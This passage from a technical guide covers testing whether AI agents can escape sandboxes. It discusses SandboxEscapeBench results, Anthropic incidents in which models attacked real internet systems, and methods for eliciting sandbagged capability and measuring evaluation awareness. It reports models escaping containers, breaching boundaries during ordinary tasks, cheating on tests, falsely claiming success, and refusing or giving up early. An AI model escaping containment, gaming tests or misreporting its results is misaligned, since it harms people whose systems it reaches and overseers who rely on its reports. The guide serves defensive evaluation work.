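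The July review had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while collecting material for METR, which has agreed to investigate independently. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further incidents as serious as these four. Even a laboratory that was looking for environments with internet access right after a widely reported accident didn't have a complete list of them.

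None of the seven runs tested an inability claim, because Claude reached the internet through an open path and had no barrier to defeat. For the same reason, the many runs without an incident aren't evidence that Claude cannot escape. A reviewer who read "no internet access" in the plan and looked for exploit scores would have been assessing a barrier that didn't exist.

Anthropic has changed its explanation of the models' behaviour. In July it said the models had attacked real systems because they mistook them for part of the exercise. In September it said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and that Mythos 5 in particular had disregarded strong evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic still thinks proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. In July it also suggested that Claude might have behaved differently if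 the prompt had said it had internet access. Leaving internet access out of a prompt may therefore be better than making a false statement about it.

A basic connection check takes little effort. In the invented design, an engineer can start a virtual machine with no model in it and, from inside, try to contact an outside address that the laboratory controls, look up a domain name, and reach a neighbouring machine. The laboratory can automate these attempts and block the run if any of them gets a response. If a partner hosts the environment, the laboratory should run the check itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls the incidents a problem in the evaluation supply chain, because the same partner built all four environments.

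One check at the start of a project isn't enough, because a later mistake may go unnoticed. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident, and the two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July hadn't detected anything either. The Office of Rep. Casar, in the US House of Representatives, complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

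An environment can also match its plan and still be dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. UK AISI had deliberately given the model internet access for that test, so comparing the environment with its plan would have found nothing wrong.

### How SandboxEscapeBench works

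Once the reviewer knows that a barrier exists, she can ask whether the model can break it. Marchand and colleagues built SandboxEscapeBench to test whether models can break out of containers. Of its 18 tasks, four concern the orchestration layer (the software that starts and manages many containers), eight the runtime (the program that creates each container) and six the kernel.

An escape test needs one more barrier than the design it is testing, so each task puts a container inside a virtual machine and a flag in the virtual machine's files. If the model reads the flag, it has escaped the container, but it is still inside the virtual machine and can't harm the computer that runs the test.

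Every task contains a known weakness, such as an excessive permission or an old kernel flaw, and the researchers confirmed that each could be exploited. They give the model a command line and tell it to escape, but don't tell it which weakness is present. Experts rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need, from under ten minutes at level 1 to an hour or two at level 5. In the original experiment, each model had five trials per task, with 2.5 million tokens per trial.

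GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 escaped in every trial at levels 1 and 2, which consist mostly of configuration mistakes, and each escaped in 40% of trials at level 3. Marchand and colleagues report no successes at levels 4 and 5, but their full results list two successes in five trials for Opus 4.5 on one level 5 task. Opus 4.5 had found an unintended route in that task during development, which may explain the discrepancy.

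The researchers had to update their paper within two months of publishing the benchmark. They had tested newer models with up to 100 million tokens per trial, and Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once. The percentages below come from the full results, which include slightly fewer trials of the two older models than the paper's main text does.

| Model | Tokens per trial | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All trials | Tasks solved at least once |
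|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 41% | 0% | 0% | 49% | 9 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 41% | 0% | 14% | 52% | 10 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 69% | 0% | 33% | 66% | 14 of 18 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 71% | 0% | 47% | 68% | 14 of 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 66% | 0% | 47% | 64% | 15 of 18 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 86% | 30% | 87% | 84% | 18 of 18 |

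All the newer models did better at level 5 than at level 4. This may be chance, since there are only two level 4 tasks. Still, a designer who thinks an attack would take a human expert too long shouldn't assume it would also take a model too long.

### The model or the budget

The update makes the improvement look larger than it was. It reports that Opus 4.5 succeeded on 56% of samples and that Mythos Preview succeeded at least once on 100%, whereas the original results give Opus 4.5 a score of 49%. Marchand and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the 56% seems to be a share of tasks and the 49% a share of trials. Opus 4.5 solved 10 of the 18 tasks at least once, which is 56%, and 44 successes in 90 planned trials is 49%. The success rate rose from 56% to 100% when measured by tasks, but from about 50% to 84% when measured by trials.

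Mythos Preview also had 40 times as many tokens. The three other models with the same budget succeeded in 64–68% of trials, so the budget can't explain Mythos Preview's lead of 16–20 percentage points over them. Nobody ran Opus 4.5 with 100 million tokens, so we can't tell how much of the earlier rise, from about 50% to the mid-60s, came from better models and how much from longer trials. The budget probably accounts for some of it, because success in the original experiment rose steadily each time the budget was multiplied.

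Mythos Preview failed in 14 of its 90 trials, each time because its attack crashed the sandbox and left the model unable to give commands. Marchand and colleagues count these as failures because a crash in real use would attract attention and stop the agent. That is reasonable for a score, but the reviewer shouldn't count a crash as successful containment, since the same attack might work next time. She should record crashes separately and make sure the real design treats an unexplained one as an alarm. If the system simply restarts the sandbox and lets the agent continue, a crash sets the attacker back very little.

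### Escapes that the designers hadn't planned

While developing the benchmark, Marchand and colleagues found that models had escaped in four unintended ways. Two used the virtual machine software's default login details. The other two used a flaw in the old kernel that was easier to exploit than the planted one, or at least more familiar to the model.

These researchers specialise in sandboxes, and they had designed each environment to have exactly one way out. UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* cites one of the unintended escapes as a sign of how easily gaps appear even when security-conscious teams build the containers. In the case of the default logins, the mistake was in the virtual machine around the container, which accepted logins from inside it. A reviewer who examined only the container's settings would have found nothing wrong.

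Marchand and colleagues discovered the extra routes by reading the transcripts of successful escapes. Judged by scores alone, these runs would have looked like ordinary successes. Designers of real sandboxes usually have no successful escapes to study, because their agents aren't trying to escape. It is safer to assume that a sandbox has ways out that its designers don't know about, and to look for them deliberately.

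### A procedure for a design under review

For A1 and A2 in the invented design, the test could go as follows.

1. List every service that a run can reach, working from inside a live sandbox instead of from the diagram. UK AISI's sandboxing guidance divides isolation into tools, host and network, which makes a useful set of headings. The list should include the mirror, the service that looks up internet names, any login service on the virtual machine, and the connection that carries commands in and reports out. Anything that isn't in the plan is a finding, even if no model has attacked it yet.
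2. Copy the configuration with the same scripts and disk images that build the real environment. The copy needs the same software releases and permissions but new credentials, and at least two runs should share the mirror. Replace the internet with an imitation that records every request, and use only names that no real organisation has. Write down every remaining difference from the real environment.
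3. Plant known flaws, one at a time, and confirm by hand that each can be exploited. Some should be dull, such as a default password or an outdated release of the mirror. If the model misses most of them, its later failures will mean little.
4. Remove the planted flaws and let the model try again. Any success now is a success against the design itself.
5. Give the copy to the strongest model available, even if the laboratory will deploy a weaker one. Switch off its cyber filters, allow the full 10 million tokens and 24 hours, and let some of the runs share notes, as OpenAI's agents did.
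6. Repeat the test after any change to the model, the mirror, the permissions or the virtual machine.

In the third step, it helps to tell the model about the planted flaw in only some trials. When Marchand and colleagues did this, Opus 4.5's success rate on hard tasks roughly doubled, so a large part of its difficulty had been finding the flaw. GPT-5 gained little from the hints, except in short trials. If a model can use a flaw but can't find it, the design is in danger as soon as somebody publishes the flaw or the model leaves a note about it in another run.

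The fifth step needs both long trials and many trials. On some SandboxEscapeBench tasks, a model could succeed only after a minimum amount of work, so short attempts were useless. On others, it succeeded after very different amounts of work, which suggests that many short attempts might work as well as long ones. The reviewer won't know in advance which kind of flaw the mirror has.

Repeating the test needn't be expensive. Many of the original SandboxEscapeBench trials cost about a dollar each. A1 allows four times as many tokens, and stronger models may cost more. Even so, building the copy will probably take more money and effort than running the trials. If the laboratory keeps the scripts from the second step, it can rebuild the copy after each change.

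### A ready-made test for containers

Much of this already exists for containers. Inspect Evals' *SandboxBench* has 15 challenges. Eight involve escaping from a container, three involve sending data past network filters, and four involve finding hidden credentials. One of the escape challenges uses a container with default settings and no planted flaw. Users can also replace the supplied container with their own and have a model attack it.

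A result of "Escaped" shows that the container has a weakness. According to the documentation, "Contained" can mean either that the sandbox blocked the attack or that the agent never carried it out successfully. Some published failures had other causes. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed one credential challenge because the service it was supposed to find didn't exist in the test environment, and three models failed an escape challenge because the files they needed for the attack were missing.

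Benchmarks also differ in what they count as an escape. SandboxBench's escape challenges require the agent to write a file on the host, so a model that can only read the host's files counts as contained. SandboxEscapeBench counts reading a file as an escape. If the host holds anything secret, the reviewer should use the stricter SandboxEscapeBench rule.

She should also read the sandbox's settings rather than rely on what the design calls it. The sample "hardened" container in SandboxBench's documentation drops many privileges, but it also switches off the usual filter on the system calls a container can make. SandboxBench suggests a custom filter as an alternative, but anyone who copied the example unchanged would get a weaker container than the name implies.

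### Willingness to escape is a separate measurement

After its incidents, Anthropic built tests that resemble the procedure above but measure something different. In one set, the model gets an ordinary programming or data task that it can't finish without probing or breaking a simulated sandbox boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none.

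Another test is a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, in which the only route to the flag starts at an internal package server. None of the released Anthropic models tested carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat on tasks did so in 38% of runs.

Anthropic deliberately made the flaws in the second test simple so that the result would depend on a model's willingness to attack rather than its skill. The released models' scores of zero are therefore evidence about propensity and don't support A1, even though the test involves a package server. The specially trained version's score shows that a change in training can alter a model's willingness.

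### What a clean result leaves open for A1

A reviewer can start testing A1 without a model by having an engineer try to store a file on the mirror with the shared read credential. If the engineer succeeds, A1 is false, and the laboratory has to change the permissions before any further test makes sense.

Suppose it doesn't work, and the model then fails in every run against the clean copy. How strongly this result suggests that the mirror is secure depends on the planted flaws. Let *q* be the chance, before the test, that the mirror has a flaw the model could use, and *p* the chance that the test would expose such a flaw. If no run succeeds, the chance that the mirror has such a flaw becomes *q*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *qp*).

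If the reviewer starts with *q* at 50% and the test would expose 90% of flaws, a clean result lowers the chance to about 9%. If the test would expose only 10%, a clean result lowers it only to 47%, so her estimate barely changes. Without the planted flaws, she couldn't tell which case she was in.

A good result with planted flaws probably overstates *p*, since the model may remember published flaws from its training. Zero-days, which are flaws unknown to anyone who could fix them, are more worrying. Marchand and colleagues deliberately left them out of SandboxEscapeBench because there is no fixed set to test against. A model that finds 90% of the planted flaws might find only 30% of zero-days, and a clean result would then lower the chance that the sandbox contains one from 50% to only 41%.

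More trials and stronger attackers can raise *p*, but no number of failed attacks shows that the mirror has no unknown flaws. Marchand and colleagues warn against treating failure at a given budget as proof that a vulnerability is absent. The reviewer can record in the register that this model, with this budget, failed to misuse this release of the mirror, and what share of the planted flaws it found. The laboratory should still design the rest of the system on the assumption that an agent may one day control the mirror.

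### Applying the test to A2

For A2, the evidence about the container differs greatly from the evidence about the virtual machine. The reviewer should assume that a model as strong as Mythos Preview will escape through any known weakness in the container. Careful settings and timely updates remove known weaknesses, but Marchand and colleagues recommend treating ordinary Docker containers as insufficient by default.

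According to their summary, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also warns that standard containers aren't generally a strong enough security boundary on their own. It recommends virtual machines as a minimum, with a container inside to remove network access and other privileges that the program doesn't need. The invented design has both layers, so it meets the minimum if the engineers removed the unnecessary privileges.

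The container therefore mostly slows the agent down, and A2 depends on the virtual machine. SandboxEscapeBench can't support that part of the claim because it doesn't test escapes from the virtual machine. Failing all 18 tasks wouldn't show that a model can't break out of the virtual machine, because the model would never have got far enough to try.

To test the virtual machine, the laboratory should give the model full control inside it, as if the model had already escaped the container. An agent that gets out would then be on a physical computer, so the test needs a spare one with the same hardware and virtualization software and nothing important on it. Its only connection should be a single monitored link that carries the model's commands, and testers can wipe the machine afterwards. This takes more work than running SandboxEscapeBench, but it tests the barrier the design relies on.

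If the laboratory can run only one of the two tests at first, it should attack the copy of the mirror, because more of the design depends on A1 than on A2.

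## Whether a failed test shows that the model lacks the ability

Suppose the model in the invented design attacks the copied mirror in many runs and never gets through. This supports A1 only if the model failed because it lacked the ability, so the reviewer also has to check A5, the assumption that the capability tests showed the model's full ability. To do that, the reviewer has to read what the model did in its failed runs, then change the test conditions and see whether it still fails.

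### Seven other reasons for a failure

| Reason | What the transcript shows | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Too small a budget | The model is still trying new approaches when its tokens or time run out | Give it several times as much |
| Missing tools | It tries to run programs that aren't installed | Install whatever deployment offers, plus standard attack tools |
| A weak agent program (the software that passes commands and results between model and sandbox) | It loses track of earlier findings or never sees the end of a long output | Use the deployment program or a better one |
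| Refusal | It declines, or asks for proof of authorisation | State the authorisation; use a version that rarely refuses |
| Giving up | It calls the task impossible and stops with most of its budget left | Tell it to continue; start new runs |
| A broken task | It fails even when it has the solution | Repair the task and repeat the run |
| Sandbagging | Perhaps nothing; sometimes reasoning about doing badly on purpose | Train it on the task and test it again |

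Several of these are common, as Marchand and colleagues found when they examined transcripts from SandboxEscapeBench, their test of container escapes. They had a Claude model read one transcript for each combination of model and task, and looked for failed runs in which the model stopped issuing commands before its budget ran out. This happened in 92.3% of GPT-5.2's failures, 80% of GPT-OSS-120B's and 66.7% of GPT-5-mini's, but in none of Claude Opus 4.5's or Haiku 4.5's. There were only 18 tasks, so 92.3% must mean 12 failures out of 13. Such small samples make the exact percentages imprecise, but the difference between GPT-5.2 and the Claude models is too large to be chance.

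GPT-5.2 escaped in 27% of trials, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that newer training may have weakened its skills as an agent, but they couldn't check this. A simpler explanation is that it often gave up too early. It regularly stopped after 20 to 30 commands and declared the task impossible or beyond its abilities, yet more than 10% of its successful runs were over 100 messages long, so it could sometimes succeed if it kept going. A reviewer who saw only the scores might conclude that a sandbox that couldn't contain GPT-5 was safe for GPT-5.2.

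Refusals are easy to undercount. GPT-5.2 refused 4 of the 18 tasks in its first reply, but a search of every transcript found refusal phrases in about 46% of its runs. Typically the model had started work and then wouldn't continue until somebody confirmed it had permission. Some of these runs still succeeded because the model carried on after objecting, so the reviewer should count the runs that failed after a refusal rather than discard every run that contains one.

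In the later runs of up to 100 million tokens, the sandbox had stopped responding in 15 of GPT-5.5's 32 failures, 20 of Opus 4.6's 31 and 19 of GPT-5.4 Pro's 30. The model had usually crashed it early, while attempting an exploit. Much of the stalling and guessing in these transcripts came after the crash, so it doesn't explain the failure.

The reviewer also can't rely on a model's own account of why it failed. GPT-5.2 called tasks impossible although the researchers had working solutions for all of them, and DeepSeek-R1 falsely claimed success in 86.7% of its failures. To check for broken tasks, Marchand and colleagues also ran a version in which the model received the solution. The invented laboratory could likewise give the model the solution for each flaw it plants in the copied mirror. If the model doesn't refuse and still can't exploit the flaw, something is wrong with the test.

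### What a larger budget can change

Opus 4.5 kept working until its tokens ran out, so its failures are stronger evidence of inability than GPT-5.2's. Even so, they show only what it couldn't do with 2.5 million tokens. Across all the SandboxEscapeBench tasks, each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

In an invented example, a model succeeds in 10% of trials at 100,000 tokens and 25% at 1 million. If its success rate keeps rising by 15 percentage points with each tenfold increase in tokens, it should reach 40% at 10 million, the budget in A1. On harder tasks, the rate might stay at zero up to 1 million tokens and then rise at the same pace, so the model would fail every test up to that budget and still succeed in 15% of trials at 10 million. A score of zero at a small budget therefore doesn't rule out any particular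 success rate at a larger one.

This line averages over many weaknesses, so the reviewer can't use it to predict what will happen to one mirror. Success against a single weakness might stay at zero for a long time and then jump. The line also flattened on the hard tasks in the 100-million-token runs. Marchand and colleagues attribute this largely to crashed sandboxes and call the finding inconclusive, so it doesn't show that the models had reached the limit of their ability.

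She can, however, plot how many tokens the model used for each planted flaw it succeeded on. If it was still adding successes near the end of its token budget, the test was too short.

### Matching the conditions of deployment, or exceeding them

For a capability test, a laboratory should switch off the safeguards around the model, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra, and if possible remove the model's trained tendency to refuse. Refusal is a poor substitute for inability in a containment design, because nobody in deployment will ask the agent to attack the mirror. A model that would refuse such a request might still attack the mirror on its own initiative when it is stuck on a task, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Removing refusals changes the model slightly, so the laboratory should also test the deployed version.

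The test should give the model tools and an agent program at least as good as those it will have in deployment. A weak agent program can hide most of a model's skill, as in the GPT-4 Turbo example that Barnett and Thiergart use. The invented agents can install packages from the mirror, so a test sandbox with fewer packages would make the model look weaker than it is.

Testing beyond the deployment budget makes sense because ten runs that share notes have 100 million tokens between them, even though A1 gives each run only 10 million. One long run imitates ten cooperating ones imperfectly, but it is easy to set up.

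Giving a model hints about a planted flaw lets evaluators test its ability to use the flaw separately from its ability to find it, but hints can also mislead the model. Marchand and colleagues suspect that hints narrowed GPT-5's search too early, so the laboratory should keep some trials without hints.

Further training on the task can deal with refusal, giving up and sandbagging all at once. However, outside reviewers can rarely train the model, and the training may add abilities that the deployed version lacks, in which case the test would overstate the risk. For a safety claim, overstating the risk is better than understating it, though it could lead a laboratory to reject a sound design.

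### When the result depends on what counts as cheating

METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure this for GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent program. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

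METR's time-horizon estimates from the same runs differed by a factor of more than 20, depending on how it scored cheating. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a much wider interval of 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. Counting the cheating attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours.

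METR doesn't consider any of the three robust. Its tasks also provide little information at this length, since only five of the 228 are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. METR still concluded that Sol's software skills weren't far beyond those of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores OpenAI had supplied.

In a test of A1, much of what METR calls cheating is the ability the reviewer wants to measure. An agent that exploits a bug in its environment to get a better result is doing what the containment design assumes it can't do. Marking that as a failure would hide evidence of the ability. Before the test, the laboratory should decide to count any outcome named in A1 as a success, whatever route the model took, provided the route also exists in deployment. If the model exploits something that exists only in the test, such as the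 scoring program, the tester should record it separately.

The opposite problem is that a model that is too scrupulous can score lower than its ability would allow. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes 16 transcripts from cyber and AI research tests in which the model found a way to score more points but rejected it as "gaming" the test or as against the test's spirit. The instructions for the mirror test should therefore say that every route is permitted.

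### Looking for sandbagging

Those 16 transcripts came from an audit for sandbagging. Anthropic took 850 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests, 500 of them on chemical and biological weapons, 200 on cyber skills and 150 on AI research. A grading model rated each on a ten-point scale for signs of sandbagging or general strangeness. Those 16 and two others from biology tests were the only 18 to score above the lowest level. Anthropic saw no sign that sandbagging had affected any result.

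This is moderately good evidence that Opus 5 wasn't openly planning to underperform. However, Anthropic calls the audit lightweight, and it covered only what the transcripts showed. OpenAI accepts that a model's actions alone can't conclusively distinguish sandbagging from a real lack of ability. The chain of thought, which the model writes out before it acts, can help if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning.

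Anthropic ran the chemical and biological tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has no safeguards, but took the cyber transcripts from the final model. To use the cyber results for A1, a reviewer would need to find out how often the model had refused.

### Recovering hidden ability

Researchers usually study sandbagging by training a "password-locked" model to do badly unless the prompt contains a password, then using the password to see how much ability the lock hides. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team train such models, along with harmless ones, and another team try to identify which were sandbagging. Further training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every sandbagging model. Changing the prompt didn't do so reliably, and training on different tasks or training the models not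 to refuse didn't work.

Such training also improved some of the harmless models, so a higher score afterwards doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. Reviewers of a containment design can accept this uncertainty, because they need to know what the model can do, regardless of why it scored lower before. Detecting sandbagging is harder than recovering the hidden ability. Taylor and colleagues couldn't reliably tell sandbagging models from harmless ones, and OpenAI reports that Astra seems able to sandbag unnoticed when told to.

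A second method changes the model's internal activity and leaves its training alone. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, compared a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) when it answered honestly and when it held back. The average difference gives a direction, *v*. They then replaced each activation *h* with

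*h* − (*h* · *v*)*v* + *t*\**v*

where *t*\* is the value along that direction when the model is honest. The second term removes the current value and the third puts in the honest one. Across eleven password-locked models, this recovered 94–101% of the lost performance on multiple-choice questions, about as much as further training. Two to five pairs of examples were enough to find the direction.

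The method also worked on a small model that had learned through trial and error to fail whenever its prompt suggested an evaluation. That model answered 85% of questions correctly without the suggestion and 4% with it, and the method recovered about 99% of the difference. Le and colleagues found that the method had little effect until the value crossed a threshold, which may explain why earlier, smaller adjustments had failed.

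It is unclear how well either method would work on a model that sandbags for reasons of its own. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore than such a model, and both of their sandbaggers came from the same base model. Le and colleagues' method requires examples of honest behaviour for comparison, but a laboratory that suspects sandbagging may not know when its model is being honest. The direction depended on how the researchers had induced the sandbagging, so they couldn't find it in one kind of sandbagger and use it on another. The method failed on models with "circuit-breaking", training that redirects their internal processing, and gave mixed results on writing code.

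*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) lists studies of induced sandbagging, and these also use models that researchers locked on purpose. For A1, the evidence favours training on demonstrations as close as possible to the real task. The laboratory could train the model on successful attacks on the planted flaws, then give it a clean copy of the mirror. The trained model would be more dangerous than the one the laboratory plans to deploy, so the laboratory should keep it isolated and delete it afterwards.

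### Does the model know that it is being tested?

A model that holds back only in tests must have some ability to recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Developers usually measure this by counting how often the model mentions in its reasoning that it might be in a test. The system cards for Astra and Opus 5 report these rates.

| Model | Setting | Runs in which the model mentioned it |
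|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning | Apollo Research's tests for deception and sabotage | 50.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one setting lower | The same tests | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5, same setting as the row above | The same tests | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's simulation of its internal coding work | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same simulation | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | UK AISI's tests for sabotage of safety research | 9.8% |
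| Claude Opus 5 | The same kind of test, continuing a run in which sabotage had begun | 2.8% |

Opus 5 and Astra were given different tests, so the table doesn't show that Opus 5 is less aware than Astra. UK AISI attributes Opus 5's low rates mainly to new methods for making tests realistic. When UK AISI asked the models directly to tell real deployment data from an artificial copy, Opus 5 was right 95% of the time and Opus 4.7 was right 72% of the time.

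Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic examined an early version of Opus 5 with a tool that translates a model's activations into words. During an expense-checking task, the tool produced phrases about a lenient grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's visible text mentioned one. Anthropic had selected transcripts that looked suspicious, so the example doesn't show how common this is, but it suggests that the rates in the table are too low.

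Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of bad behaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, partly because Astra so often recognised the tests. Recognising a test is less of a problem when the test measures ability. A capture-the-flag exercise is obviously a test, but a model that knows this may still do its best. Telling the model that the exercise is authorised may even raise its score by preventing refusals.

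A model's awareness that it is being tested can lower its score even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. In a version of ExploitGym with a decoy server, OpenAI found that when Astra reasoned about how it would be graded, it mostly considered whether the task was intentionally impossible. A model that suspects this may give up early. The reviewer should compare success rates on planted flaws between runs where the model mentions being tested and runs where it doesn't. A large gap would be a reason to doubt A5, although the gap could also arise because the model mentions tests more often on harder tasks.

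### A checklist for A5

For the invented design, the reviewer should do the following before she accepts any failed test as evidence for A1, A2 or A4.

1. Confirm that the model version, permissions, tools, agent program and budget are at least as favourable to the model as in deployment.
2. Check that each planted flaw works by giving the model the solution in one run.
3. Record the main reason for every failure. Another model can sort the transcripts, but a person should check a random sample from each group.
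4. Set aside failures that followed a refusal, an early stop, a crash or a technical error, and repeat those runs under better conditions.
5. Extend the budget if new successes were still arriving near the end.
6. Repeat the test with a version that rarely refuses, and with one trained on successful attacks.
7. Fix the scoring rule in advance, and report how the result changes if suspected cheating counts differently.
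8. Look for signs of sandbagging and evaluation awareness in the successful runs as well as the failed ones.

Suppose the laboratory reports 500 failed attempts on the mirror, and the reviewer finds that the model refused in 120, gave up early in 90 and crashed the sandbox in 40. Only the other 250 are evidence that the model couldn't do the task.

### If nobody can prove that elicitation was complete

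Even if a design passed every item on this list, Barnett and Thiergart's objection that tests can't establish upper bounds on a model's abilities would still stand. They also point out that further training might reveal skills that people can demonstrate, such as exploiting known flaws, but that nobody can supply examples of a kind of flaw no human has discovered. A model that narrowly fails the separate parts of a task may also learn what it lacks while working on the task.

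They are right, and A5 as written is too strong. No test can confirm that "the capability tests showed the model's full ability." The laboratory can replace this claim with one that includes a margin, so that the conclusion still holds if the testers missed some of the model's ability. METR did something similar for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, but gave a range of 75 to 350 minutes, the top of which is more than twice the estimate, and judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors.

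For A1, the margin is the difference between what the model gets in the test and what it gets in deployment. The invented laboratory could write:

> The model failed against the clean mirror even though it had 100 million tokens per attempt, pointers to the mirror's most exposed parts, and no filters, and had been trained on successful attacks against the planted flaws. We assume it will do no better with 10 million tokens and none of this help.

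The laboratory also needs several methods that would fail for different reasons. The Frontier Model Forum recommends varying the prompts and comparing different kinds of assessment. Reading transcripts can reveal that a model gave up, but may miss a model that hides its intentions. Training on demonstrations doesn't depend on the model's honesty, but it requires good examples. Editing activations requires a sample of honest behaviour, but no demonstrations of a successful attack. If all these methods indicate the same level of ability, A5 is much more credible than after one test, however long.

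The methods aren't fully independent, because they all examine the same model and the same people may have designed them. None would reveal an ability that the model didn't use under any of the tested conditions. But the new wording, unlike the old, can be refuted by evidence. If another team later gets the same model through the same mirror with 10 million tokens and no special help, the margin was too small, and the reviewer should reopen every assumption that relied on it.

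## From the success rate per attempt to the risk across a deployment

Of the invented laboratory's 500 failed attacks on the copied mirror, 250 count as evidence that the model couldn't exploit it. Assumption A1, that the agent cannot exploit the mirror, has to hold for 20,000 runs a month. The reviewer therefore has to work out how often a rare success will occur in that many runs, and how high the success rate could be even though 250 attempts produced no successes.

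### Rare successes among many runs

Let *p* be the success rate per attempt, which is the share of single attempts in which the model succeeds under stated conditions. Let *N* be the number of opportunities, the occasions in deployment on which the model could make an attempt. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *N* fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one success is

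1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each run has probability *p* of success, the expected number of successes in *N* runs is *Np*. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, a laboratory that does 20,000 runs a month should expect an average of two successes a month, with an 86% chance of at least one. Yet a test of 300 attempts at the same rate would have a 97% chance of producing no successes.

| Success rate per attempt | Expected successes in 20,000 runs | Chance of at least one | Chance that 300 test attempts show none |
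|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 200 | almost 100% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | almost 100% | 74% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 86% | 97% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 18% | 99.7% |
| 1 in 2 million (A1) | 0.01 | 1% | over 99.9% |

A test of 300 attempts will usually detect a model that succeeds once in 100 attempts, but it will usually miss one that succeeds once in 1,000. That second model would still get through the mirror about 20 times a month.

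### What a clean test rules out

Suppose all *n* attempts in a test fail. To find an upper bound on *p*, the reviewer looks for the rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance. She solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the true success rate were above the upper bound, a test of *n* attempts would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. When *n* is greater than about 30, the bound is close to 3/*n*.

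SandboxEscapeBench originally gave each model five trials per task. If a model fails all five, the upper bound on its success rate is 45%, so it might still succeed almost half the time. If it fails 300 attempts out of 300, the bound falls to 1%, and with the laboratory's 250 it is 1.2%. At a 1.2% success rate, agents would get through the mirror about 240 times a month. The reviewer has no particular reason to expect that many successes, but she can't rule them out from her test.

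To hold the chance of any success during the month to 5%, she would need a rate per run no higher than 1 − 0.95^(1/*N*), or about 0.051/*N*. For the test's bound of 3/*n* to be that low, *n* has to be about 58 times *N*, which is 1.17 million clean attempts for one month of the invented design. If the laboratory tested at the same pace as it deploys, this would take almost five years, but a finding about A1 lapses after 90 days.

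A1 as written is stricter still. Showing with 95% confidence that the success rate is at most 1 in 2 million takes about 6 million attempts with no successes. At $1 per attempt, probably an underestimate for runs of 10 million tokens, each renewal of the finding would cost $6 million.

### The same problem in aviation

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini argued that nobody could demonstrate the reliability that regulators and customers wanted from some software. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled that the immediate trigger for the earlier paper was a requirement of fewer than one failure per billion hours. By the calculation above, demonstrating that rate would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

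They thought that combining tests with other evidence, including the record of past repairs, models of a system's structure and the use of good engineering practice, would justify somewhat stronger claims, though still not strong enough ones. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* says that the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises that such reliability is hard to demonstrate by testing.

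If every invented run lasts the full 24 hours, A1 allows one success in 48 million hours. That is about 20 times less demanding than the aviation requirement, but it has the same difficulty. Strigini (2025) points out that a formal argument can show that one claim is outlandish and that a more modest version might be provable. The more modest version of A1 is that the model gets through the mirror in at most 1.2% of runs.

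A long record of trouble-free service is weak evidence that an agent can't get through the mirror. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years. Ordinary users are unlikely to run into such a fault, but an agent looking for a way through the mirror might find it much sooner.

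One objection to this arithmetic is that the true rate may be exactly zero, because the mirror may have no flaw that the model can use. The reviewer's estimate of the risk for the month then depends on what she believed about flaws before the test. Suppose she put the chance of a usable flaw at 50%. If she thinks every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely for such a flaw, then after 300 attempts without a success, the chance of one during the month is 0.3%. If she instead thinks any usable flaw would have a success rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance after the same 300 attempts is 43%.

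### Counting the opportunities

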